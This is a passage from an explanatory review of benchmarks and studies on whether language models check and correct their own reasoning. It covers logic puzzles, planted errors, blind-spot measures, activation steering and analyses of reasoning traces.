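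Logic puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, but o1-preview wrote about 9,400 tokens on each and GPT-4o about 950. A compute-matched baseline would give GPT-4o ten attempts and keep any answer that satisfied all the clues. GPT-4o solved 14% of the smallest logic puzzles. If each attempt at any of them had an independent 14% chance of success, ten attempts would solve

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

This is not far below o1-preview's 92%. The real figure would probably be lower, since some puzzles are harder than others and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts would probably help much less on the 150 larger puzzles, of which GPT-4o solved none and o1-preview solved 36.

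Two models in the Qwen family allow a comparison at the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, solved 19.5% of the logic puzzles and 31.5% of the Sudokus, while the conventional Qwen2.5-32B solved none of the logic puzzles and 3.5% of the Sudokus. QwQ again wrote much more, about eight times as much on logic puzzles. Its additional training may also have taught it better methods of deduction as well as a habit of checking. On drop quotes, QwQ placed far fewer letters correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, partly because it often did not finish.

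Practice on similar puzzles may also raise scores. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang and colleagues, 2026) altered familiar logic games by making them more complex, adding unusual elements or making them unsolvable. Scores fell substantially, even for models that did best on existing benchmarks. Greater complexity caused most of the difficulty, but models also struggled with small rule changes that did not make a puzzle harder. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised patterns. A model with a well-practised method for standard Sudoku may rarely guess wrong and so have little to correct.

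Chen and colleagues reduced the risk that models had seen the answers by choosing recent puzzles, many of them published between September and December 2024. This protection weakens with each new generation of models, because their training text may include the websites the puzzles came from.

### How exact match punishes long answers

Exact match makes small differences in accuracy look very large. GPT-4o's 66.0% of correct clues corresponds to only 1.3% of completed crosswords. If a crossword had 20 clues and each answer had an independent 66% chance of being right, the chance of getting all of them right would be

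0.66²⁰ ≈ 0.00025

This is about 0.025%, or one crossword in 4,000. A model would have to answer 96.6% of the clues correctly to complete half of such crosswords. A near-zero exact-match score is therefore not evidence that a model lacks reflection in particular, because any source of error, including a gap in general knowledge, has the same effect.

Clues in a real crossword are not independent, because the words share letters. The 5×5 crosswords printed in the paper have ten clues each, so if the clues were independent, the expected score would be the accuracy per clue raised to the tenth power, which is a useful comparison.

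| Model | Correct clues, 5×5 crosswords | Expected exact match if clues were independent | Actual exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 73.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 87.2% | 25.4% | 50.0% |
| **o1-preview** | 95.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

GPT-4o completed about as many crosswords as expected if it had answered each clue in isolation. The reasoning models completed more than this would predict, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer puzzles. Using crossing letters to correct stray errors would produce this pattern, but so would finding some crosswords easy and others very hard, so it is only weak evidence of checking. GPT-4o's 4.0% is also just two of the 50 crosswords of this size.

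No model completed an acrostic, so exact match cannot separate the models on this task. However, o1-preview got at least half of the parts right in 90% of the acrostics.

### In defence of the design

LR²Bench still comes closer to spontaneous reflection than the feedback loops and critique tests it criticises. The model gets no error signal, no second turn and no finished answer to judge, so any contradiction it finds is in its own work. Reasoning models also had their largest advantage over conventional ones on logic puzzles and Sudoku, where checking should matter most and general knowledge least.

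DeepSeek-R1 returned a complete answer to every 9×9 Sudoku, and all the answers were wrong. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so each wrong grid must have repeated a digit in a row, column or box, or changed one of the given digits. R1 could have detected either error from the puzzle and its own answer. It either did not check the grid, checked it badly, or found the error and could not repair it. The score does not show which of these happened.

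Chen and colleagues also do not claim to have observed that process in detail. They write that the responses were too long and complex for a fine-grained analysis and that they examined only some typical behaviours. They list this as a limitation, along with their use of puzzles instead of real-world problems.

### Scoring the check and the next move

In *FineReason*, a different group, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), object that final-answer accuracy leaves most of a model's intermediate reasoning unexamined, so they test individual steps in the middle of a puzzle. Their benchmark uses Sudoku, logic grids, graph colouring and the Game of 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24.

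For each puzzle, a program explores the possible moves by depth-first search. It follows one line of moves until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the most recent choice and tries another. The result is a tree of partial solutions, and the program can label each one as solvable or unsolvable. The researchers took 500 partial solutions from each kind of puzzle and used them in two tasks:

- In state checking, the model says whether a partial solution can still lead to a full one.
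- In state transition, the model makes the next move. From a solvable state, it should make one new move that keeps the puzzle solvable. From an unsolvable state, it should undo the last move.

| Puzzle | o1, state checking | o1, next move | GPT-4o, state checking | GPT-4o, next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudoku** | 81.0% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| **Graph colouring** | 94.6% | 65.0% | 56.4% | 49.4% |
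| **Game of 24** | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.6% | 23.0% |
| **Logic grids** | 88.8% | 77.6% | 52.4% | 10.0% |

Testing the tasks separately reveals a weakness that a final score would not show. Half of the 500 Sudoku states were dead ends, but GPT-4o flagged only 20 states as unsolvable, 16 of them correctly. It treated nearly every state as solvable, so it would seldom have had a reason to backtrack when solving a puzzle itself.

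The accuracy on logic grids is harder to interpret because 406 of those 500 states were unsolvable. A model that always answered "unsolvable" would score 81.2%, not far below o1's 88.8%. But o1 identified 93.8% of the dead ends with few false alarms, so it was not giving the same answer every time.

Models can also rank in opposite orders on whole puzzles and on separate steps. In the Game of 24, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 83.7% of whole puzzles and o1 solved 54.1%, although o1 did better on both step tasks. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that whole-puzzle scores may be an unreliable measure of reasoning. The step tasks may also leave out something that helps a model solve the whole puzzle, such as a good sense of which combinations to try first.

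Most models made better moves from solvable Sudoku states than from unsolvable ones, and the most frequent error was a failure to backtrack correctly. But the scoring requires a model to undo exactly one move, so it fails if it jumps back two moves, even if that is where it made the wrong assumption. It also fails if it undoes the move and tries an alternative in the same turn, which was the second most common error among the reasoning models. Either response could be sensible in ordinary problem-solving, so part of the measured weakness is a failure to follow an unusual instruction.

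Even these scores do not measure spontaneous reflection, because the experimenters start every check. In the state-checking task, they ask the model whether the puzzle is still solvable and tell it to look ahead. To test repair separately from detection, they include the correct label for each state in the next-move prompt, so that a mistaken check cannot spoil the move.

### Setting the amount of reasoning through the input

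Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LongReasonArena*, criticise LR²Bench for covering only six kinds of problem, all constraint satisfaction problems. They asked models to work out the answers to several hundred programming exercises from the website LeetCode by reasoning, without running any code. The amount of work an exercise needs depends on the input. Finding a word in a grid of letters, for example, takes more steps if the word is longer.

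To estimate the work required, the researchers ran a correct program on each input and counted the lines of code it executed. A line inside a loop counts each time it runs. They then sorted the problems into three levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lines executed** | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| **GPT-5** | 84.2% | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 66.1% | 29.1% | 17.6% |
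| **o3** | 65.4% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps grew tenfold. Researchers can increase the difficulty gradually and generate new inputs that no model has seen, which is an advantage over LR²Bench's fixed collection of puzzles. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5's Level 3 score to 33.6%. Letting the small model Qwen3-8B use 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 made almost no difference, so the token limit was not restricting its performance.

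A correct answer still does not show how the model found it. Ding, Ma and colleagues estimate that working through a Level 3 problem in full takes at least a million tokens. Qwen3-8B solved 8.5% of these problems within 32,000 tokens, so it must have guessed or found a shorter route. The researchers had already tried to exclude problems with shortcuts by dropping any exercise for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five Level 3 test inputs. Because this filter removed exercises that those two models could solve, it may also have lowered their scores relative to the other models.

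Unlike LR²Bench, the study also looked for backtracking failures in the traces of one model, QwQ. In the word-search exercise, the solver moves between neighbouring letters and has to turn back when no neighbour continues the word. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily as the word grew longer, and the model struggled at about 20 letters. On average, it found only 4.9 distinct partial paths per puzzle. In one trace, it repeatedly followed the same few paths to dead ends and never tried the branch that led to the answer.

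GPT-5 then reviewed QwQ's wrong answers across the whole benchmark and flagged backtracking failures in 89.2% of them. But the definition included any failure to explore the alternatives adequately, which could describe most wrong answers to a search problem. The study also gives no equivalent figure for correct answers.

Some of these failures may come from poor recall. GPT-5 also classified 71.1% of the wrong answers as cases where QwQ had forgotten or misread something earlier in the text. In an exercise that only required finding two numbers with a given sum, 98% of QwQ's equations were correct, but it sometimes missed a number it needed that had already appeared in the list. A model that cannot recall which paths it has tried will keep returning to them, even if it readily reconsiders its steps.

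### Counting the guesses that a solver must undo

The number of possible answers to a puzzle is a poor measure of how much backtracking it requires. A Sudoku with many empty cells, for example, may still be solvable by elimination. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use the size of the solution space to measure difficulty, and they calculate it inconsistently. For a 4×4 Sudoku they multiply the options for each cell, which gives 4¹⁶. For a 5×5 crossword they give 26 × 5 × 5, or 650, although multiplying the options for each cell would give up to 26²⁵.

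*ZebraLogic* (2025) offers a more direct measure of backtracking in logic puzzles. It runs each puzzle 32 times through Z3, an automatic solver that makes assumptions and backtracks after contradictions, and records the average number of contradictions, called conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by simple forward deduction, while one with many requires extensive backtracking, at least from Z3. The 4×4 Sudoku above should produce no conflicts, because every cell is forced in turn.

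*Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) applies the measure in ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of puzzles with about as many possible answers as the original puzzles but substantially more conflicts. If a model solves puzzles with few conflicts but fails at puzzles of the same size with many, differences in general knowledge or answer length cannot easily explain the gap.

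*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) rated Sudoku puzzles in a similar way, by the average number of guesses made by a program that applied a few simple strategies and guessed when it got stuck. A language model trained on Sudoku solved almost all puzzles with low ratings and about half of those rated between 3 and 3.5. Beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and compares them, helped the model more on harder puzzles. Part of the search can therefore take place outside the text the model writes.

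Both ratings depend on the solver that produced them. A puzzle that forces a simple program to guess may be solvable without guessing by a program with more sophisticated deduction rules, and the Sudoku rating's developers call it imperfect for related reasons. A high rating makes it less likely that a model solved the puzzle without backtracking, but does not rule it out. Finding out what a particular model did still requires reading its trace.

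A failed guess also differs from an overlooked mistake. A solver that writes "suppose this cell is 2" has marked the 2 as uncertain and can be expected to return to it after a contradiction. When a model adds 340 and 68 and writes 398 instead of 408, it treats the result as a fact, and nothing in the text marks the number for later review. A model could test its guesses systematically and still never recheck a sum. Puzzles with more conflicts are a more thorough test of how a model handles failed guesses, but they test whether it catches overlooked mistakes only when it happens to make one.

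## Planted errors in the model's own text

Instead of waiting for a model to overlook a mistake, researchers can plant one in text that the model has to continue as its own and then look at what it writes next. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also puts the same mistake into a user's message, which helps to show whether a model that leaves the error in its own text could have corrected it.

### The same error in two places

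One item in the benchmark asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the wrong answer, 3. In the internal condition, this answer appears at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from it. In the external condition, the same words appear at the end of the user's message, and the model starts a new reply. Neither condition requires the model to judge the answer, whereas CriticBench does. In the paper's example, the model left the 3 uncorrected when it was in its own text, but told the user the answer was 2 when the error was in the message.

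Tsui built three datasets:

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The planted answers are off by one or pick the wrong one of two numbers.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that it led to a wrong answer. The mistakes include misreadings, bad plans and faulty calculations.
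- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems, with errors that a language model really made while solving them.

A model's accuracy is the share of items on which it reaches the right final answer despite the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's own reply. The blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own reply.

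Placing the same error in a user's message and in the model's own reply separates a failure to check from an inability to solve the problem better than any other design in this field. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but leaves it in its own reply, lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

As in CriticBench, however, a model can succeed by solving the problem again, so the external score shows that the model could correct the error, but not that it would recognise the faulty step.

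### How large the blind spot is

Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error.

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SCLI5** | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
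| **GSM8K-SC** | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| **PRM800K-SC** | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, corrected one of the 286. A model of that size can surely answer which letter comes after A, so it must have failed to use that knowledge.

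Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the easiest questions, correcting 42.7% of the errors in its own replies but 99.7% of those in users' messages. This may be partly because planted text such as "The answer is 3" reads as a complete reply, so the model is most likely to stop there. On such questions, the test partly measures whether a model adds anything to a finished answer, which is different from checking a step halfway through a calculation. The form of the planted text cannot be the whole explanation, because the open models on average did best on the easiest questions.

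A more serious limitation is that every item contains an error, as in Li's detection test, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. On 142 of the SCLI5 questions, the model must pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, so it can find the right answer just by rejecting the planted one.

### What "Wait" and extra training change

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui concludes that the models already had the ability to correct these errors but lacked a trigger for it. The experimenter wrote the "Wait", as with the sentence added in *Reasoning Shift*, so the corrections that followed were not spontaneous. The results also don't show that adding the word would help in ordinary use, because Tsui did not report how often it makes a model change a correct reply.

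Training may explain why the trigger is missing. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations, and Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in several public collections of these. In four widely used collections for ordinary models, the median example contained none, and 95% contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or select example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

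To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average.

| Dataset | Error in the reply, before training | Error in the reply, after training | Error in the user's message, before | Error in the user's message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SCLI5** | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| **GSM8K-SC** | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
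| **PRM800K-SC** | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

On the first two datasets, the ratio fell partly because the model got worse at answering when the error was in the user's message, which is not a gain in self-correction. Its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose by much more, and that is real progress. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking. But a model trained on reasoning traces also learns to work in smaller steps, and Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement, but not all of it, to the corrections themselves.

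Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B offers the cleanest comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Its average accuracy across the three datasets on errors planted in its own reply was 4.5% with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. On GSM8K-SC, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" in 72.5% of cases, without being asked to check or given the word. This is strong evidence that reasoning models start checking on their own, at least after errors like these.

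### Who wrote the error, and whose turn it is

Moving an error from the model's reply to the user's message makes the error appear to come from someone else, and it also makes the model start a new turn instead of continuing an old one. A new turn normally calls for a full answer to the question, whereas a continuation only has to fit the text so far. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two changes and claims only that conversational role matters, not that authorship does.

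Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Tsui averaged the activations at the last token of the error in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that represents the change of role. Adding or subtracting such a direction while the model runs is called steering.

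Steering Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards those it had when the error was in the user's message raised its accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's message, so the steering direction accounts for only part of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, which suggests that the word works in some other way.

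At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn and only then corrected the error. This fits the idea that starting a new turn matters, and not just who appears to have written the error.

### Text the model would not have written

A planted error may be one the model would never make. If the text doesn't resemble the model's own writing, the model may be more likely to check it for mistakes than it would its own work, and the test will overestimate self-correction. An unfamiliar style could also disrupt the model's usual behavior and lead the test to underestimate self-correction.

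*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares errors planted in a model's own text with errors planted in another model's. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B altered something in it, such as a decimal point or an operator. The first model then continued from the altered text. In a second version, it continued from another model's opening, altered in the same way.

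| Model on GSM8K | No planted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| **QwQ-32B-Preview** | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| **Command R7B** | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

The origin of the text mattered a great deal for QwQ. Silver and colleagues found that the model often did not begin its usual self-questioning when the opening was in a different style. The origin made little difference for the other three models. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, corrected some errors openly. In one problem, the altered opening gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and the model pointed out that the rate in the question was 1.2.

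Even when the error is planted in the tested model's own opening, a different model wrote that error. Silver and colleagues warn that such errors may be artificially easy to correct. They suggest planting wrong continuations that the tested model considers highly probable, but they had no access to those probabilities.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted errors further into the work. They took nine open reasoning models' own correct traces, cut them off at five different points and inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or some other disturbance. Each model then continued eight times from each point. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer nearly every time. The two strongest models stayed above 99% after five wrong steps in succession. These are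 high scores partly because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved.

They also inserted correct steps written by another model, a control that Self-Correction Bench lacks. In one example, a model responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. Expressions of doubt became more common after these correct steps too, though less so than after errors or irrelevant text. Some of the "reflection" after a planted error is therefore a reaction to unfamiliar text and would not occur after the model's own mistake.

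Style also affected the models when the content stayed the same. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the traces, the share of sentences expressing doubt in the models' continuations fell to 7.6%, about half the normal rate, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step, however, can do little for models that already recover on their own. It improved the success rate on logic problems by less than one percentage point.

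In a further test, one model continued another's trace. QwQ-32B succeeded in 97.1% of cases when it took over from a much weaker reasoning model and in 99.3% when it continued its own trace. This seems to conflict with the collapse of an earlier version of QwQ in Silver and colleagues' experiment. But both models in this test were reasoning models, so the borrowed traces probably had a familiar style. Together, the two studies suggest that the style of a trace matters more than which model wrote it.

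### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model's final answer can be right even when the reasoning trace before it ends in a wrong answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace for each problem in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of competition problems. Each opening stopped just after an arithmetic error. Four reasoning models had to continue the trace and then give an answer to the user. Three were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was Qwen3-4B.

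In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted opening gives 3 + 4 as 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued from there, found ten eggs left over and ended its trace with $20. In the answer to the user, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, found nine eggs left over and gave the correct $18, without mentioning that it had changed anything.

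The R1 models recovered from the error silently in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and corrected it openly in the trace in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly much more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. It recovered silently in 20.1% of GSM8K cases.

Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery "hidden self-correction" and take it as a sign that the model detects the error internally. If they are right, counting words such as "wait" misses much of the model's checking. But the model might have memorised the answers, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again, so they varied the test to examine both possibilities. The table gives the rate of hidden recovery on GSM8K.

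| Version of the test | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| **Problem rewritten with new numbers and names** | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| **Question hidden from the model** | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| **Answer starts "Based on my thinking above"** | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| **Trace ends immediately after the error** | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

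Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high recovery rate. GPT-5 rewrote the problems with different numbers and a different setting, so the old answers no longer applied, and the rate stayed high.

The controls for ignoring the trace are less convincing. Hiding the question forces the model to use the trace, but the trace repeats most of the facts. In the egg example, it still includes the 16 eggs Janet started with, the three she eats, the four she uses and the $2 price of each egg. The model can solve the problem again from those numbers without detecting that 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong. This version also doesn't show what the model does when it can see the question.

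The phrase "Based on my thinking above" encourages the model to rely on the trace. It lowered the recovery rate for all four models, by more than 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model. This drop is consistent with some recoveries coming from solving the problem again. The high recovery rates when the trace ended immediately after the error also fit this explanation, because the model then had to do most of the calculation in its answer.

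### Correction or bypass

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, offer a different explanation for similar results. They altered a step in a model's own correct solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer without commenting on the error in 94.5% of cases, an outcome they call "silent bypass". It explicitly corrected the error in 1.6% and gave a wrong answer in 3.9%. According to them, the model can solve problems this easy without relying on the written steps, so a wrong step does little harm.

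The written steps mattered more on harder problems. When numbers in long arithmetic expressions were altered, Gemma gave a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar increase in wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of R1 followed the errors much less often than either model, but like them it bypassed most of the errors on GSM8K (83.9%).

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to tell bypass from correction by reading the text. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations, and when they varied its instructions, the share it classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of continuations that ended in a wrong answer stayed the same. Two people who classified a sample agreed closely with each other, and they classed as bypass many continuations that the model had labeled "self-corrections".

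Unlike Gemma's, the R1 models' traces in Phan and colleagues' experiment carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, and only the answer to the user differed from that conclusion. Still, solving an easy problem a second time would produce the same pattern without the model having to notice anything wrong with its first attempt.

### Steering with the critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in the models' activations. They took questions on which a model gave the right final answer both in a normal run and after a planted error had spoiled its trace. At a given layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer, subtracted the average for the normal run and then averaged the differences over all the questions:

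v = mean over questions of (h after a planted error − h in a normal run)

Here, h stands for the averaged activations. They call v the "critique vector". To steer a model, they add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the model's tendency to criticise, and a negative one should weaken it.

The results mostly followed that pattern. On GSM8K with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. Steering also affected the task of finding errors in finished solutions, although some models then flagged more correct solutions as wrong. The tokens that the vector made more likely included "Wait" and "however" for the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" did not have the same consistent effect.

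The vector is therefore related to checking, but its exact meaning is uncertain. The final answer contradicts the trace after a hidden recovery but not in a normal run. The vector might represent that contradiction, which arises once the model has written a different result, rather than the earlier detection of the error.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the difference merely reflected the presence of a planted error in the trace. They trained a classifier to separate successful recoveries from failures, using only cases with a planted error, and it separated them well. But only the failures agreed with their traces, so this test leaves the same question open.

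Positive steering helped only slightly on problems without planted errors. It raised the largest R1 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on GSM8K, from 57.7%. That starting point is strangely low, because the same model scored about 96% on GSM8K in the paper's other unsteered test.

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also tested mistakes that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions. When a model's error appeared in a user's message, the same model reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors from one collection of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% of the errors planted in GSM8K-SC.

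The blind-spot formula is useless for these errors. Tsui selected them because the model had not corrected them, so accuracy in the internal condition is zero, and the formula gives 100% whenever the model corrects even one in the external condition. Tsui defends planted errors by arguing that natural ones mix two causes of failure. A model may fail to correct its own error because it never checks or because it cannot solve the problem. The low scores in the external condition suggest that the second cause is common.

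For that reason, planted errors are a good way to test whether models fail to use knowledge they have. But Tsui says the 64.5% blind spot results from the test's design, so we shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary use. Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum estimate of the share of natural errors the models could have caught. Even that may be slightly too high, because Tsui did not compare the results with plain second attempts.

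Other researchers have described the finding more broadly. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) seeks a mathematical explanation of why "generating a token" makes a model less able to detect an error in it. But in Tsui's main experiment, the model had not generated the tokens that contained the error.

Hidden recovery is also much rarer after natural errors. In Phan and colleagues' runs without planted errors, a wrong trace was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of all runs, though most runs contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its trace in 17.5% of GSM8K runs, and it recovered in about 11% of those runs (1.9% of all runs). After planted errors, it recovered in at least 55%.

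Phan and colleagues infer that models rarely use their critique ability without an inserted error, but problem difficulty could also explain the gap between planted and natural errors. They planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in problems the models could usually solve, while the natural errors came from problems the models had failed. A fairer comparison would take an error from a model's failed attempt at a problem it usually solves and insert it into a new trace.

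Some evidence suggests that models register natural errors internally. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. The classifier's score was how often it ranked a wrong solution as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 0.95 on complete solutions. In a test on the first step alone, it scored 0.79, while a classifier that saw only that step's words scored 0.59. Yet when the model rated its confidence out of five, it gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87.

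The classifier could just be recognising hard problems, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The classifier still rated the wrong ones as more suspect in several ordinary models, but not in a version of R1, for which only 14 problems had produced both kinds of solution. The evidence for reasoning models is therefore weak.

The signal was also of little use for improving answers. Steering two Qwen models away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most four points and sometimes lowered it. Asking the models to try again after every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Even using the answer key to choose which answers to retry raised it by only one point.

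## What reasoning traces show about unprompted checking

Researchers can read a model's unaltered reasoning traces to see how often it checks its own work and what effect the checking has. Planted errors show how it reacts to a mistake that someone else put in its text. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) followed the answer through each trace from eight reasoning models. The models often kept checking after they had an answer, but they seldom changed it.

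### Following the answer through a trace

Kang and colleagues had a language model read each trace line by line and mark every candidate answer. A program then graded each candidate as right or wrong. The language model only had to recognise the quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it found in a sample of 100 traces.

The researchers call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and they classify it by what happened to the answer. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and a model writes this invented trace:

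| Text of the trace | Candidate | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53." | 53 (wrong) | None, as this is the first candidate |
| "Wait, I counted the multiples of 15 twice. There are 6, so 47." | 47 (right) | Correcting |
| "Check: 27 are divisible by 3 only, 14 by 5 only and 6 by both. That makes 47." | 47 (right) | Confirming |

If the model had subtracted 7 instead of 6, the first reflection would have replaced one wrong answer with another. If the final check had ended at 48, it would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A check counts as confirming if it repeats the previous answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Everything up to the first candidate answer counts as forward reasoning.

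### How often the answer changes

The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Each wrote 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks, from the fairly easy MATH500 to AIME 2024 and 2025. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

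The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. The first candidate answer came earlier on MATH500 than on the harder AIME, and more candidates followed it. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection does not suit the difficulty of the task. However, a model working on a hard problem may do more of its checking before it reaches a candidate answer.

### What a confirming check is worth

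The 2% figure understates how useful the checks were, because it is a share of all reflections, and most reflections start from a right answer. Suppose 100 traces contain four candidate answers each, which gives 300 reflections, and 80 of the first answers are right. If the model then corrects four of the 20 wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones, only 1.3% of its reflections are corrections, but it has fixed a fifth of its mistakes and raised its accuracy from 80% to 84%.

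Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. They trained a small model to recognise the first candidate answer and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning there. The traces became 29.9% shorter, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which increased the number of wrong answers by about a quarter. Some of the loss may have occurred because the first model stopped traces too soon. A second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether more checking would help, reduced the loss to 2.9 percentage points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

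A check that confirms an earlier answer has missed an error only if that answer was wrong. A better measure of checking is how often a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one. In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, this happened in only about 4% to 6% of cases. That is stronger evidence of poor checking than the share of reflections that confirm an earlier answer, although a model may get several chances to correct an error in one trace.

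### Reconsideration before the first answer

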